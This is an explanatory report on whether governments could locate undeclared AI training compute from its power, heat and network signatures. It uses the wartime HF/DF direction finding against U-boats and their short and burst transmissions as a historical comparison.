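# Locating unregistered AI training compute from its emissions: the HF/DF precedent and whether brief or intermittent signatures can evade detection

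## What does it mean to locate unregistered training compute?

Unregistered training compute is hardware for developing artificial intelligence (AI) that its owner should have declared under a law or an international agreement but did not. Locating it means finding the building or buildings that house it without the owner's help. Several groups have drafted agreements that would require such declarations, but none is in force, so the task is still mostly to prepare by working out what a government could find if it had to look.

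German submarines (U-boats) in the Second World War provide a partial precedent. They had to report by radio, and their crews kept messages short in the belief that an enemy needed time to locate the source of a signal. High-frequency direction finding (HF/DF, or "huff-duff") removed that protection because its operators could read the direction of a shortwave signal almost as soon as it began. An AI site also gives off signals that its owner cannot fully suppress. The question is whether running the chips only in short or irregular bursts would protect the site, or whether a network of sensors would still detect it, as Allied receivers detected the U-boats. No published work appears to make this comparison, and it is a hypothesis to test against the evidence.

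### Why the rules count computing power

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips run the model on text, images or practice problems, compare its output with a target and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP.

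That number appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is built. It also depends on expensive hardware that only a few companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The two loosest would prohibit runs above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

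All such rules bind only the computing that someone can observe. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the way to get around almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. States competing with each other have a strong temptation to do this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it is unlikely to hold back unless it can check on its rivals. A few undeclared sites could therefore prevent states from signing an agreement at all.

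The question became more pressing in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They named competition as the obstacle, because it puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the request and stressed that the signatories were asking to prepare for later coordination, not to change pace now.

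On 6 August Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress, turned the letter's general request into 23 recommendations. The twelfth is that intelligence agencies should develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute. They argue that inspecting declared data centres can work only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. They would build that confidence from intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and chip supply chain records, much as US agencies already track fissile material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also worry that governments may want a deal before technical methods of AI verification are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work. By some optimistic measures,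 barely 50 people in the world work on those methods.

Arms controllers have long used the term "national technical means" for sensors that a state uses to check compliance with an agreement without the other side's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues include detecting heat from orbit and monitoring energy use in this category.

### Detecting, locating, identifying

"Finding" a data centre involves three tasks that require different evidence. Detection establishes that a large load exists somewhere, for instance because a region consumes 50 megawatts more than its known customers account for. Location establishes where the load is. Identification establishes that the site is training an AI model rather than running an existing model for users, mining cryptocurrency or smelting aluminium.

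Succeeding at one of these tasks does not mean succeeding at the others. A satellite photograph can locate a building to within metres without showing what it is used for. A recording of the current in the building's supply cable might reveal training, but making one requires already knowing which cable to measure. The tasks were much less separate for an HF/DF operator in the Atlantic, because a single transmission in a German naval format revealed that a vessel was present, what direction it was in, and that it was a U-boat.

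What an investigator must show depends on the rule. If the rule requires owners to register every cluster of chips above a certain size, an unregistered cluster is a violation whatever it computes, and the investigator need only show that the building holds AI chips. If the rule limits only training, the investigator must show what the chips were doing, which is much harder from a distance. Wasil and colleagues add that a warning should come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. If a training run lasts three months and the search for the site takes a year, the warning comes after the run has ended.

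### A hidden site and a hidden workload

A violator can hide a forbidden training run inside a known site, or hide the whole site. Baker and colleagues separate these cases in their verification scheme. One goal is to account for everything that known AI data centres do. Another is to make sure that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

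The difference matters because inspectors at a known site can negotiate access, attach power meters, copy the data that passes between chips, use security features built into the chips, and interview the staff. Baker and colleagues discuss all of these methods and think that, with enough research, the methods could give states real confidence. Most of them are useless against a hidden site until someone finds it, which leaves intelligence work and the occasional insider who talks. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of national intelligence unclear, and they class satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to their main methods.

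Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into keeping monitored sites compliant, preventing new chips from leaving the system, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first as the permitted amount of computing falls. They also find that the eight proposals devote more of their measures to monitored sites than to this search. If officials could track every new chip from the factory onward, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began, though there are many of those.

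The naval comparison applies to hidden sites. A hidden workload at a declared site is more like a coded message that a licensed radio operator slips into ordinary traffic, because the listener already knows where the transmitter is. Still, a power reading that can distinguish training from other work inside a declared data centre could, in principle, also help to identify an undeclared one.

Three emissions might reveal a hidden site. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to carry out of the building. The site also has to draw a large amount of power from the public grid, or from generators that the owner has to install and fuel. The chips exchange data throughout a training run, mostly over short indoor cables, but also over outside lines if the owner splits the run between sites.

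All of these differ from a radio message in two ways. A U-boat captain chose when to transmit and could in principle stay silent for days, but nobody can train a model without making heat. The captain's message also took only seconds to send, whereas a training run has to do a fixed amount of arithmetic, which takes roughly the same energy however the owner schedules it.

### How big is the thing to be found?

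Analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them draw about 13 megawatts and 100,000 draw about 130. Koopmanschap and Barten round down to one kilowatt per chip, which makes 10 to 13 megawatts a reasonable range for a site of 10,000 chips. Cooling adds to these figures. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site full of them would draw less power for the same capacity.

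The number of chips also fixes how long a run takes. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the number format common in training. If a large run sustains 40 per cent of that, which is a fair working assumption, then 10^26 operations require

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

An owner can spread those chip-days over many chips or over many months.

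| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.3 kW each | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 3 days |

Some proposals would limit the speed of computing as well as the total. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit anything faster than 10^19 operations per second and require a license for anything faster than 10^17. At the H100's peak rate, those limits correspond to about 10,000 chips and about 100 chips. Searchers would be looking for a load of 13 megawatts at the larger site and 130 kilowatts at the smaller one. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers with loads of about 130 kilowatts.

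The training runs that a search would need to find are also getting smaller. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations.

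Smaller training runs are harder to find, as the table suggests. If a given ability needs 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, an owner with 10,000 chips can finish in a month rather than most of a year, which leaves less time to detect the run. The owner could instead keep the old schedule and use 1,000 chips. That site would draw a tenth of the power and give off a tenth of the heat, and far more innocent sites would resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. More organisations can also afford the smaller site, so there are more possible violators to watch.

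People already disagree about how bad this is for verification. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on checking compute. The example was Plan A, which proposes that developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

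A third, Vladimir Nesov, thought the inference was too hasty. Kaplan was speaking of most models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold also has to match the amount of computing at which dangerous abilities appear, which may differ from the amount used for a typical release. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a developer using the methods of late 2026 would still need about 10^26 to match it.

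These are one forum user's guesses, but the distinction between a typical model and a dangerous one is sound, and the guesses help specify what to search for. A secret project to reproduce Fable 5.0 would need roughly 10,000 H100s drawing 13 megawatts for nine and a half months, or 100,000 drawing 130 megawatts for a month. If training methods became another three times as efficient, the 10,000-H100 site would need only a little over three months.

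## How did HF/DF locate a transmitter that was on the air for only seconds?

The operator of a 1930s direction finder tuned in a signal and turned a loop of wire until the sound faded, which happened when the loop stood broadside to the incoming wave. That faint point, called the null, gave the line on which the transmitter lay. Large loops are awkward to turn on a ship. In 1907, Ettore Bellini and Alessandro Tosi removed the need to turn them by fixing two loops at right angles and connecting each to a small coil. The two coils reproduced the direction of the wave inside an instrument called a goniometer, where the operator could search for the null by turning a third coil with a knob.

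The operator had to find the null by sweeping past it, then coming back and closing in with smaller movements. The gaps between Morse dots and dashes kept producing false nulls. A good bearing usually took about a minute.

### Why U-boats had to transmit, and how they kept it short

German command could not order its U-boats to stay silent because it relied on their reports to direct attacks on convoys. A surfaced U-boat's bridge stood less than twenty feet above the water, and according to the Naval Submarine League, its lookouts could see less than ten miles on a clear day. Command therefore spread boats in a line across the shipping routes. The first boat to sight a convoy reported it at once, and headquarters directed the others to it. Boats seldom radioed each other directly. According to *German U-Boat Communications*, a wartime Allied intelligence summary, they transmitted to a shore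 station, which rebroadcast each report so that the whole pack received it.

Headquarters also wanted boats to report their fuel, position and weather. The US Navy's *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence* records that by the spring of 1944 the High Command needed weather reports so badly that it accepted the risk of Allied fixes on the boats that sent them. The boats had orders to submerge for several hours after sending and to keep changing position.

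Since the boats had to transmit, the German navy shortened what they sent. Its code books of *Kurzsignale* (short signals) replaced phrases with groups of four letters. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Kurzsignale on German U-boats* works through an example from the 1944 edition, in which a boat reports a convoy of 16 to 20 steamers in a given naval grid square. The radio operator looked up the phrase and the position in a sentence book, which gave three four-figure numbers. He added a key number to each, turned the results into letters with a second book, and added three letters that stood for his boat. Then he enciphered everything on the Enigma machine and put a short marker in front so the shore station would recognise it as a short signal. An experienced operator could send the result in about 20 seconds. A separate code for weather reports packed pressure, wind, cloud, swell and temperature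 into 23 or 24 letters.

Against an operator who needed a minute, 20 seconds looked like good protection.

### How the set displayed a bearing at once

Equipment fast enough for such signals came from research on thunderstorms. The British physicist Robert Watson-Watt wanted to know where the radio pulses from lightning came from, but each pulse was too short for an operator to locate by turning a knob. In 1926 he and Jock Herd described an instrument that replaced the moving coil with a cathode-ray tube, in which a beam of electrons draws on a glowing screen. They wrote that it could take the direction of a signal lasting a thousandth of a second.

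Each loop in their first installation had five turns of wire, each running 1,200 feet horizontally and about 150 feet vertically. Watson-Watt explained in *An instantaneous direct-reading radiogoniometer* that large aerials let the team keep amplification low, because uncertainty grew quickly as amplification rose. An observer could read the screen to about one degree. Watson-Watt added that smaller loops already worked and that a compact visual direction finder for general use would be worth developing. The paper appeared in a public journal thirteen years before the war.

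Later shore stations usually worked with Adcock aerials instead of loops. A loop has horizontal wires, which pick up waves coming down from the upper atmosphere and so give false nulls. An Adcock aerial does without them. It consists of vertical masts in two pairs, one pair on a north-south line and the other on an east-west line. A radio wave reaches one mast of a pair slightly before the other, and the difference between their voltages is the useful signal. It is greatest when the wave travels along the line joining the masts and zero when the wave arrives broadside. For a wave of strength *A* from a bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, the two pairs give

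V(north-south) = A cos θ

V(east-west) = A sin θ

Two identical receivers amplify these voltages. One output moves the electron beam up and down the screen and the other moves it from side to side. Because both rise and fall together with the radio wave, the beam draws a straight line through the centre, tilted at the angle

θ = arctan [V(east-west) ÷ V(north-south)].

The strength *A* cancels out, so a weak signal produces a shorter line at the same angle. If the east-west voltage is three units and the north-south voltage is four, the line points to about 37 degrees. The operator reads the angle off a scale around the rim of the tube.

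HF/DF was fast because the beam repeated this stroke so rapidly. The British naval set, the FH4, converted every signal to 450,000 cycles per second before displaying it. A Morse dot sent by hand lasts about a twentieth of a second, long enough for the beam to trace the line more than 20,000 times. A 20-second message was therefore hundreds of times longer than the instrument needed, and the only remaining delay was the time the operator took to read the screen. Shortening messages further by hand would have made no difference, so German engineers later turned to an automatic burst transmitter called Kurier.

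The line on the screen has two ends, so a signal at 37 degrees looks the same as one at 217. A third aerial, the sense aerial, distinguishes the two. It receives equally from all directions, and its signal rises and falls in step with the loop or mast signal if the wave comes from one side and in opposition if it comes from the other. In the FH4, the sense signal switched the beam on for only half of each cycle, so only the half of the line pointing at the transmitter remained. Bauer (2004), in *HF/DF An Allied Weapon against German U-Boats 1939-1945*, calls this a "poor man's" solution, because the set had no room for a third receiver and the operator had to switch one of the other two over to the sense aerial.

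### What made the bearings wrong

The method relies on the two receivers being identical. If one amplifies 10 per cent more than the other, a signal from 45 degrees appears nearly 3 degrees off. If one delays the signal slightly more, the line opens into an ellipse and the operator has to judge its long axis. Bauer reports that the aerial cables therefore had to come from the same reel and match in length to within an inch. The set had more than 41 tuning adjustments, and engineers could align it fully only after it had warmed up for six hours. In daily use the operator fed one test signal to both receivers and adjusted them until the screen showed a clean diagonal line.

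The upper atmosphere caused errors that no adjustment could remove. Shortwave signals travel long distances by reflecting off the ionosphere, a layer of charged gas that begins several tens of kilometres up. When that layer tilts, it reflects the signal sideways as well as down, so the signal arrives from a direction other than the transmitter's. The tilt changes from minute to minute.

The worst problem on ships was interference from their own masts, funnels and rigging, which picked up a radio wave and sent it out again, sometimes more strongly than the original. The resulting errors could exceed 20 degrees, so most engineers thought accurate shortwave direction finding at sea was impossible. A team under the Polish engineer Wacław Struszyński, working for the Admiralty, solved much of the problem with an aerial that sailors called the "birdcage". It sat at the top of a mast, and a balancing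 circuit cancelled the mast's influence on the sense aerial.

The errors that remained were large but steady, so the navy could measure them. A second vessel circled each newly equipped ship at about a mile, transmitting from every five degrees, while the operators recorded the error in each reading. They had to repeat this for each frequency. Covering the whole band used by U-boats would have taken more than 500 correction curves per ship, which Bauer considers unmanageable. But the Germans used few frequencies, and an Admiralty list of July 1943 had only 44. With the curves, operators could correct most bearings to within 3 to 5 degrees.

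### From bearings to a fix

One bearing gives a line on the map, and a second station's bearing gives another. The transmitter should lie where they cross. How useful that crossing is depends mainly on distance, because a small angle opens into a wide gap far away. The sideways error is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angular error:

| Distance to the transmitter | Sideways error at 2 degrees | Sideways error at 5 degrees |
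|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 0.9 km | 2.2 km |
| 1,000 km | 35 km | 87 km |
| 3,000 km | 105 km | 262 km |

The precision of a fix also depends on the angle at which the bearings cross. If two stations are each 1,000 km from a U-boat, their bearings are each uncertain by 2 degrees, and the lines cross at right angles, the U-boat is somewhere in a box about 100 km from corner to corner. If the lines cross at 30 degrees, the box stretches to about 270 km. Stations strung along one coast get these narrow crossings when they take bearings on a U-boat in mid-ocean.

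Using more stations improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel, so the average of four readings is about twice as accurate as a single reading. But a tilted ionosphere can push neighbouring stations' readings in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shared error. In 1944 British naval intelligence set up groups of five stations close together to average their bearings. Simple averages worked poorly, and the analysts got better results when each operator graded his own reading and they gave the doubtful ones less weight.

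The stations also had to listen to the same message, and a short signal left little time to alert them all. In January 1941 the Atlantic area had only seven stations, according to *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, and each took bearings on its own. By the end of the war more than 40 American, British and Canadian stations contributed. A "tip-off" system linked them. A station that heard a U-boat passed the alert by landline, and a transmitter at San Juan, Puerto Rico, repeated it on four frequencies to cover the entire Atlantic, including ships at sea.

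German procedure made U-boat signals easier to intercept. The boats tuned exactly to the frequency of their shore station, which the Allies could hear day and night, and the station kept fixed quiet periods in which boats could report. Allied operators therefore knew the frequency and format to expect, and often the minute. People searching for undeclared computing start with much less information, because they do not know where to look in a whole country's electricity use or heat.

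### A set on the escort ship

A shore fix 100 km across could warn a convoy to change course, but it could not direct an attack on its own. A receiver on an escort vessel could direct one, because the U-boats that mattered most were already close. Mason (1992), in *HF/DF or Huff Duff*, explains that operators learned to distinguish the ground wave, which travels along the sea surface, from the sky wave reflected by the ionosphere. Ground waves reached only 12 to 14 miles, so a strong one meant that a U-boat was near. At that range a 5-degree error amounts to about 2 km, so the escort could follow a single bearing until its lookouts or radar found the boat, or until the boat dived.

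Britain fitted its first operational ship set, the FH1, to HMS *Hesperus* in March 1941. The improved FH3 followed in July, and by the end of January 1942 some 25 escorts and a few rescue ships had it. With both sets, the operator turned a goniometer by hand and found the bearing by ear. The FH4, which had the cathode-ray tube, first went to sea in October 1941, in one ship, by Mason's account, but it spread slowly. Bauer finds that only one of the seven escorts with convoy ONS 5 in early May 1943, HMS *Duncan*, carried it, and that the FH4 did not overtake the FH3 until the second half of 1944.

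Most escorts faced the short signals with the kind of equipment that such signals should have defeated. The *H/F & M/F D/F Report* (1943), a log kept by the escort group with ONS 5, lists every transmission the group heard and marks short signals by their opening letters. A count of its entries shows that *Duncan*'s operators, after repairing a broken switch on 27 April, took bearings on 29 of the 36 short signals they logged. Six of the seven they missed were faint. HMS *Tay*, with a hand-turned FH3, took bearings on 42, about three-quarters of those it logged. *Duncan* left on 3 May, before the main battle, and on 4 and 5 May *Tay* alone took bearings on 21 short signals and missed only a handful.

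The log does not give the accuracy of these bearings, and it omits any signal that nobody heard. Even so, the cathode-ray tube seems to be only part of the reason short signals could be located, though it usually gets all the credit. A trained man already tuned to the right frequency could often find the null of a strong signal from a few miles away within 20 seconds. The boats were also on the air for longer than their messages, because their operators tuned their transmitters with the aerial live before sending. *Duncan* repeatedly took bearings on these tuning notes. Late on 28 April it logged one at 133 degrees and, two minutes later, a short signal at 134, presumably from the same boat.

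Being close to the transmitter mattered more than having many stations. By noon on 28 April the escorts had heard eight ground-wave signals and many fainter ones, yet the Admiralty, relying on shore stations, suggested that no boat was shadowing the convoy. According to the report, the shore stations missed signals because of poor radio conditions. That night *Duncan* logged five strong signals in eight minutes. Their bearings ranged from 127 to 223 degrees, which indicated several boats.

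Combining bearings from two ships was harder than taking them. From 4 to 6 May, *Tay* and another escort, HMS *Oribi*, both had working sets but obtained only one fix between them. *Tay* announced each change of frequency over a radio channel, but *Oribi* never received the announcements.

### How much did it contribute?

Many accounts state that HF/DF contributed to 24 per cent of all U-boat sinkings, which would be nearly 190 of the roughly 780 boats Germany lost. Crypto Museum's *HF/DF* (2016), for example, repeats the figure and cites an online encyclopaedia, which in turn cites Bauer's paper. But Bauer wrote only that HF/DF "could be associated either directly or indirectly" with an estimated 24 per cent of losses, and he added in his conclusion that some sources put the share much lower. His paper condenses an earlier book, Bauer, Erskine and Herold (1997), *Funkpeilung als alliierte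 Waffe gegen deutsche U-Boote 1939-1945*, and it neither lists the sinkings nor explains how he counted them.

"Associated" is much weaker than "contributed to". It would cover a sinking in which an escort followed an HF/DF bearing, picked up the boat on radar, located it by sonar and sank it with depth charges, but it might also cover a sinking in a battle where HF/DF had only given warning the day before. The 24 per cent figure is best read as one researcher's rough estimate of how often HF/DF was involved at all. It does not measure how many boats would have survived without HF/DF.

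Timing makes it still harder to separate the causes, because several changes came at about the same time. In March 1943 U-boats sank 107 ships worldwide. In May they sank 50, and the Allies destroyed 44 U-boats, almost twice the previous monthly record. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946; chapter "Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys"), a history by US Navy analysts, credits shore-based aircraft with more than half of those 44. It also lists changes from the preceding month, including five support groups, more than 30 very long-range aircraft, better training, closer cooperation between ships and aircraft, and better use of HF/DF.

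In the battle for convoy ONS 5, HF/DF bearings gave the escorts the direction of the threat, but in fog they needed radar and sonar to attack. HF/DF activity on 4 May revealed that a pack of about 40 U-boats had made contact, but the convoy still lost 12 ships on 5 May, in bad weather and with only an hour of air cover. Fog then came down, and during the night the escorts beat off about 24 attacks without losing another ship. Over the whole battle they sank at least five U-boats.

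Codebreaking is the hardest rival explanation to assess, because its contribution was secret for thirty years. Rohwer (1979), a German naval historian, observed that the official Western histories had essentially limited their coverage of radio intelligence to direction finding, so some successes they credited to bearings may have come from decrypted messages. However, the secrecy also worked against HF/DF. Redgment (1995), in *High-Frequency Direction Finding in the Royal Navy*, notes that the files released in the mid-1970s led historians to put more emphasis on HF/DF, although later writers also introduced technical errors.

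A decrypt could reveal where headquarters meant to send a pack before any boat had transmitted from there, which a bearing could not. But decryption took time and could fail, and British codebreakers were unable to read the Atlantic U-boats' cipher for most of 1942. A bearing was available at once and did not require reading the message. Mason wonders whether radar, codebreaking and direction finding deserve roughly equal credit. That may be right for the defence of convoys as a whole, but aircraft and radar deserve more credit for sinkings.

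Counts of U-boats sunk also leave out much of what HF/DF did. A U-boat shadowing a convoy had to stay on the surface, where it could make about 17 knots. When an escort followed the HF/DF bearing toward it, the boat had to dive, and underwater it could make only about 8 knots for a short time. The convoy drew away and the pack lost its guide, even though no U-boat was sunk.

### What German command believed

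German command worried constantly about direction finding. In December 1942 it ordered boats that had refuelled at sea to move 30 miles away before reporting. On 4 January 1943 it told commanders to drop unnecessary messages and send the rest in the shortest possible form. By June, boats due to meet a supply submarine had to search for it in radio silence for two days before asking for a homing signal.

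U-boat command misjudged what the enemy could do with a bearing. On 10 August 1943 it wrote in its Current Order 38, quoted in *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, that Allied bearings were inaccurate by 50 to 60 miles and that aircraft compensated by searching with radar. This was a sound judgement of shore stations, since a 2-degree error at 3,000 km produces about that distance in nautical miles. Command also understood that an imprecise fix is dangerous when the enemy can search the area quickly. But the passage does not consider receivers on the escorts, a dozen miles from the boats, where the same angular error comes to about a kilometre.

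Bauer thinks the worst German error was keeping the boats on the exact frequencies of their shore stations. Command introduced small frequency shifts for some traffic and changed them often from October 1943, but this gave Allied operators little trouble. The Allies' success fell to what the US Navy called "mediocre" only in January 1945, when boats could transmit up to 336 kilohertz above or below the usual frequency. Moving messages to unexpected frequencies worked better than shortening them, although German stations at home also missed many messages because of the shifts.

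Meanwhile command looked for the cause of its losses elsewhere. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, by the US Navy's signals intelligence section, OP-20-G, traces the search through decrypted German messages. From early 1943 Allied aircraft carried 10-centimetre radar, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect, and U-boat crews began to report accurate night attacks "without radar". German technicians first supposed that the radar pulses were merely inaudible and added a visual indicator. It happened to detect some aircraft in the Mediterranean, so for a couple of months they thought they had the answer. Next they suspected infra-red detectors, because lookouts had reported a dull red glow on attacking aircraft, and they coated boats with special paint. In August they decided that the warning receivers' own faint emissions were giving the boats away,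 and banned the receivers. They did not recognise the 10-centimetre radar until September.

Each theory fitted some of the reports. An aircraft that appeared without warning could have been following up a radar contact, a bearing or a decrypted message, or simply flying an ordinary patrol, and a crew under attack could not tell which. Command trusted Enigma, so from the start it ruled out decryption, one of the most likely explanations. Yet by the winter of 1943-44 the Allies were reading almost all German naval traffic as it was sent, according to OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*.

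Most of the boats that could have supplied the best evidence had been sunk, and in January 1945 command was still trying to obtain it. *Current Order No. 82* (1945) required crews to keep their transmitters tuned and switched on, and to send a four-letter short signal the moment an aircraft or ship attacked, so that headquarters might learn what was sinking the boats.

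## Did even shorter transmissions defeat direction finding later?

Shorter transmissions did defeat direction finding for a time. In August 1944 the German navy began sea trials of Kurier, a device that sent a short signal in less than half a second instead of 20 seconds. According to *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, the Allies never took a bearing on a Kurier signal, and regular use of the device would have left their direction finders "helpless" until engineers could devise new equipment. The war ended before Kurier came into regular use. When Soviet submarines adopted a similar method some years later, the US Navy located them by recording the radio spectrum and then searching the recordings for the bursts.

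### How Kurier worked

Kurier sent Morse code by machine instead of by hand. *Das Kurzsignalverfahren Kurier*, a German technical account based largely on documents collected by the historian Ralph Erskine, describes a drum with 85 small iron fingers around the inside. The operator set up the message by pushing some of the fingers aside. When he pressed the start button, an arm with a magnetic pickup swept once past them, and each finger still in place produced a one-millisecond pulse. One pulse stood for a dot and two for a dash.

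Every transmission began with 25 start pulses, which took 97 milliseconds. A message of up to seven letters followed after a 20-millisecond pause and took at most 337 milliseconds. The whole signal therefore lasted no more than 454 milliseconds.

The start pulses came at 250 a second, a rate that static rarely produces. At the shore station, a filter tuned to that rate switched on the recorder, a drum of photographic paper that turned in front of a cathode-ray tube. The filter was only 10 hertz wide, so the motor on the submarine had to keep its speed to within about 2 per cent. The engineers had to replace an early windscreen-wiper motor because it ran at a different speed in the damp air of a U-boat.

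According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, Berlin had made the trials a top priority by the end of 1944, but few boats had the equipment. *The Kurier Problem* (Blois, 1947), a secret US Navy memorandum, puts the number at about a dozen. *"Kurier" System of U-Boat Communication* (U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe, 1945), written after the surrender, reported senders on two of the new Type XXI submarines. Another boat, U-234, carried a set on its last voyage but didn't use it.

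### Why the Allies could not take a bearing

The cathode-ray direction finder, which Watson-Watt had built to locate lightning, was fast enough for Kurier's pulses, but it was hard to have a receiver on the right frequency at the right moment. A boat could send up to 200 kilohertz above or below a basic frequency, and a receiver that admits 3 kilohertz at a time covers less than 1 per cent of that range. An operator searching the range had some chance of finding a 20-second signal but almost none of finding one that lasted half a second. Even if he was already on the right frequency, he would have seen a flicker on the screen that vanished before he could read the scale.

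The Allies needed several months to understand Kurier. The US Navy first saw the name in corrections, dated November 1943, to a captured German manual. By 26 August 1944 it realised that the Germans were introducing a radically new system, but it understood the essentials only by 13 December, after the British had intercepted some signals. In late January 1945 it asked for a $500,000 research contract.

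According to Blois, recognising the signal was the engineers' easiest problem, because the start pulses that triggered the German recorder could also trigger an Allied one. They began building a row of wide-band receivers tuned to neighbouring frequencies, to catch the signal without searching for it. They also tested whether a camera could photograph the flash on the direction finder's screen so that the bearing could be read.

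They also considered a method that needs no bearing. A radio wave travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if one station receives a pulse a millisecond before another, the transmitter is 300 kilometres closer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve. A third station gives a second curve, and the transmitter lies where the two cross. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the method with stations in New Jersey and Maryland. In May 1945 it reported that the results were better than expected, but that neither this method nor Adcock aerials would be free of large errors.

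The work slowed after the war ended. In November 1947 Blois judged that the navy's equipment left it "not significantly better prepared" for Kurier than it had been in January 1945.

The absence of any bearing is weaker evidence than it seems that brevity defeated direction finding, because the Germans had made only trial transmissions and the Allies had no equipment built for the purpose. The Allies may also have taken some bearings, since US archives hold a 1945 file titled "Squash fixes", and Squash was the British name for Kurier. But the British also sent test bursts with German equipment, so the fixes may have been on those.

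Evasion also depended partly on unpredictable frequencies. The Allies could intercept Kurier, though laboriously, as long as they knew the German frequency schedule. Blois thought even interception would have been hopeless if the Germans had switched to secret frequency lists.

### Recording first and searching afterwards

*Early Direction Finding Part 1 of 2* (Station HYPO, 2019), an account from US Navy codebreaking veterans, says that Soviet submarines stopped sending ordinary Morse in November 1958 and seemed to fall silent. In 1959 American analysts discovered that the submarines were sending bursts of about seven-tenths of a second. *AN/FRD-10 Circularly Disposed Antenna Array* (Historic American Buildings Survey, 2007), a report on a navy station in Hawaii, dates the silence to November 1960 and says that analysts explained it in about a month. The earlier date fits better, because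 the navy deployed its response, Project Boresight, around the world in 1960.

Before Boresight, every station in a network had to measure a signal while it was still on the air, according to the Naval Research Laboratory (2023), which developed the technology. Boresight let stations measure the signal afterwards, which the laboratory calls retrospective direction finding.

Each station kept a magnetic recorder running on whole slices of the shortwave band, whether or not anyone had heard anything. The slices did not cover the entire band, and the laboratory mentions only "significant fractions" of the spectrum. A receiver used in a later version passed 60 kilohertz at a time, so covering 2 to 32 megahertz would have taken 500 of them.

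To give a bearing, the recording also had to preserve which way the aerial was facing at each instant, which required a steady recorder. If an aerial's beam sweeps the horizon ten times a second, a timing error of one millisecond on playback shifts the bearing by 3.6 degrees. Unsteady recorders and a lack of storage had limited earlier attempts. The laboratory corrected for the recorder's unsteadiness digitally.

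When an operator at one station found a burst, he could alert the others to its frequency and time. They then went back to the same moment in their own recordings and took bearings from those. The stations' clocks had to agree closely enough for everyone to pick out the same burst. The recordings only had to be longer than the alert took to arrive, and a drum recorder that the navy later added held just two minutes. Operators could replay the burst, so they no longer had to read its bearing from a brief flicker.

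Boresight's best-known success came in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Station HYPO credits it with tracking nearly all Soviet submarines at sea. The Naval Research Laboratory says only that it gave the United States the capability to track those on their way to Cuba. According to the National Security Archive, there were four, all diesel boats. Station HYPO and the Laboratory both have reason to be proud of the work, and neither gives the number of bursts intercepted or the size of the errors.

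A member of IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the navy's underwater listening network, offers some support. He recalls being told in 1961 or 1962 that intercepted bursts had revealed Soviet submarines patrolling off the American west coast. He adds that the network would not have recognised the submarines because their sounds matched nothing in its library. Analysts could not read the messages, but the bursts still revealed the submarines' positions.

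### Larger aerials

The first Boresight stations used rings of eight aerials. A second programme, Bulls Eye, replaced them with much larger Wullenweber rings, a design German naval engineers had developed early in the Second World War. After the war, one of the two German arrays went to the University of Illinois for study, and the Soviet Union built 20 of its own.

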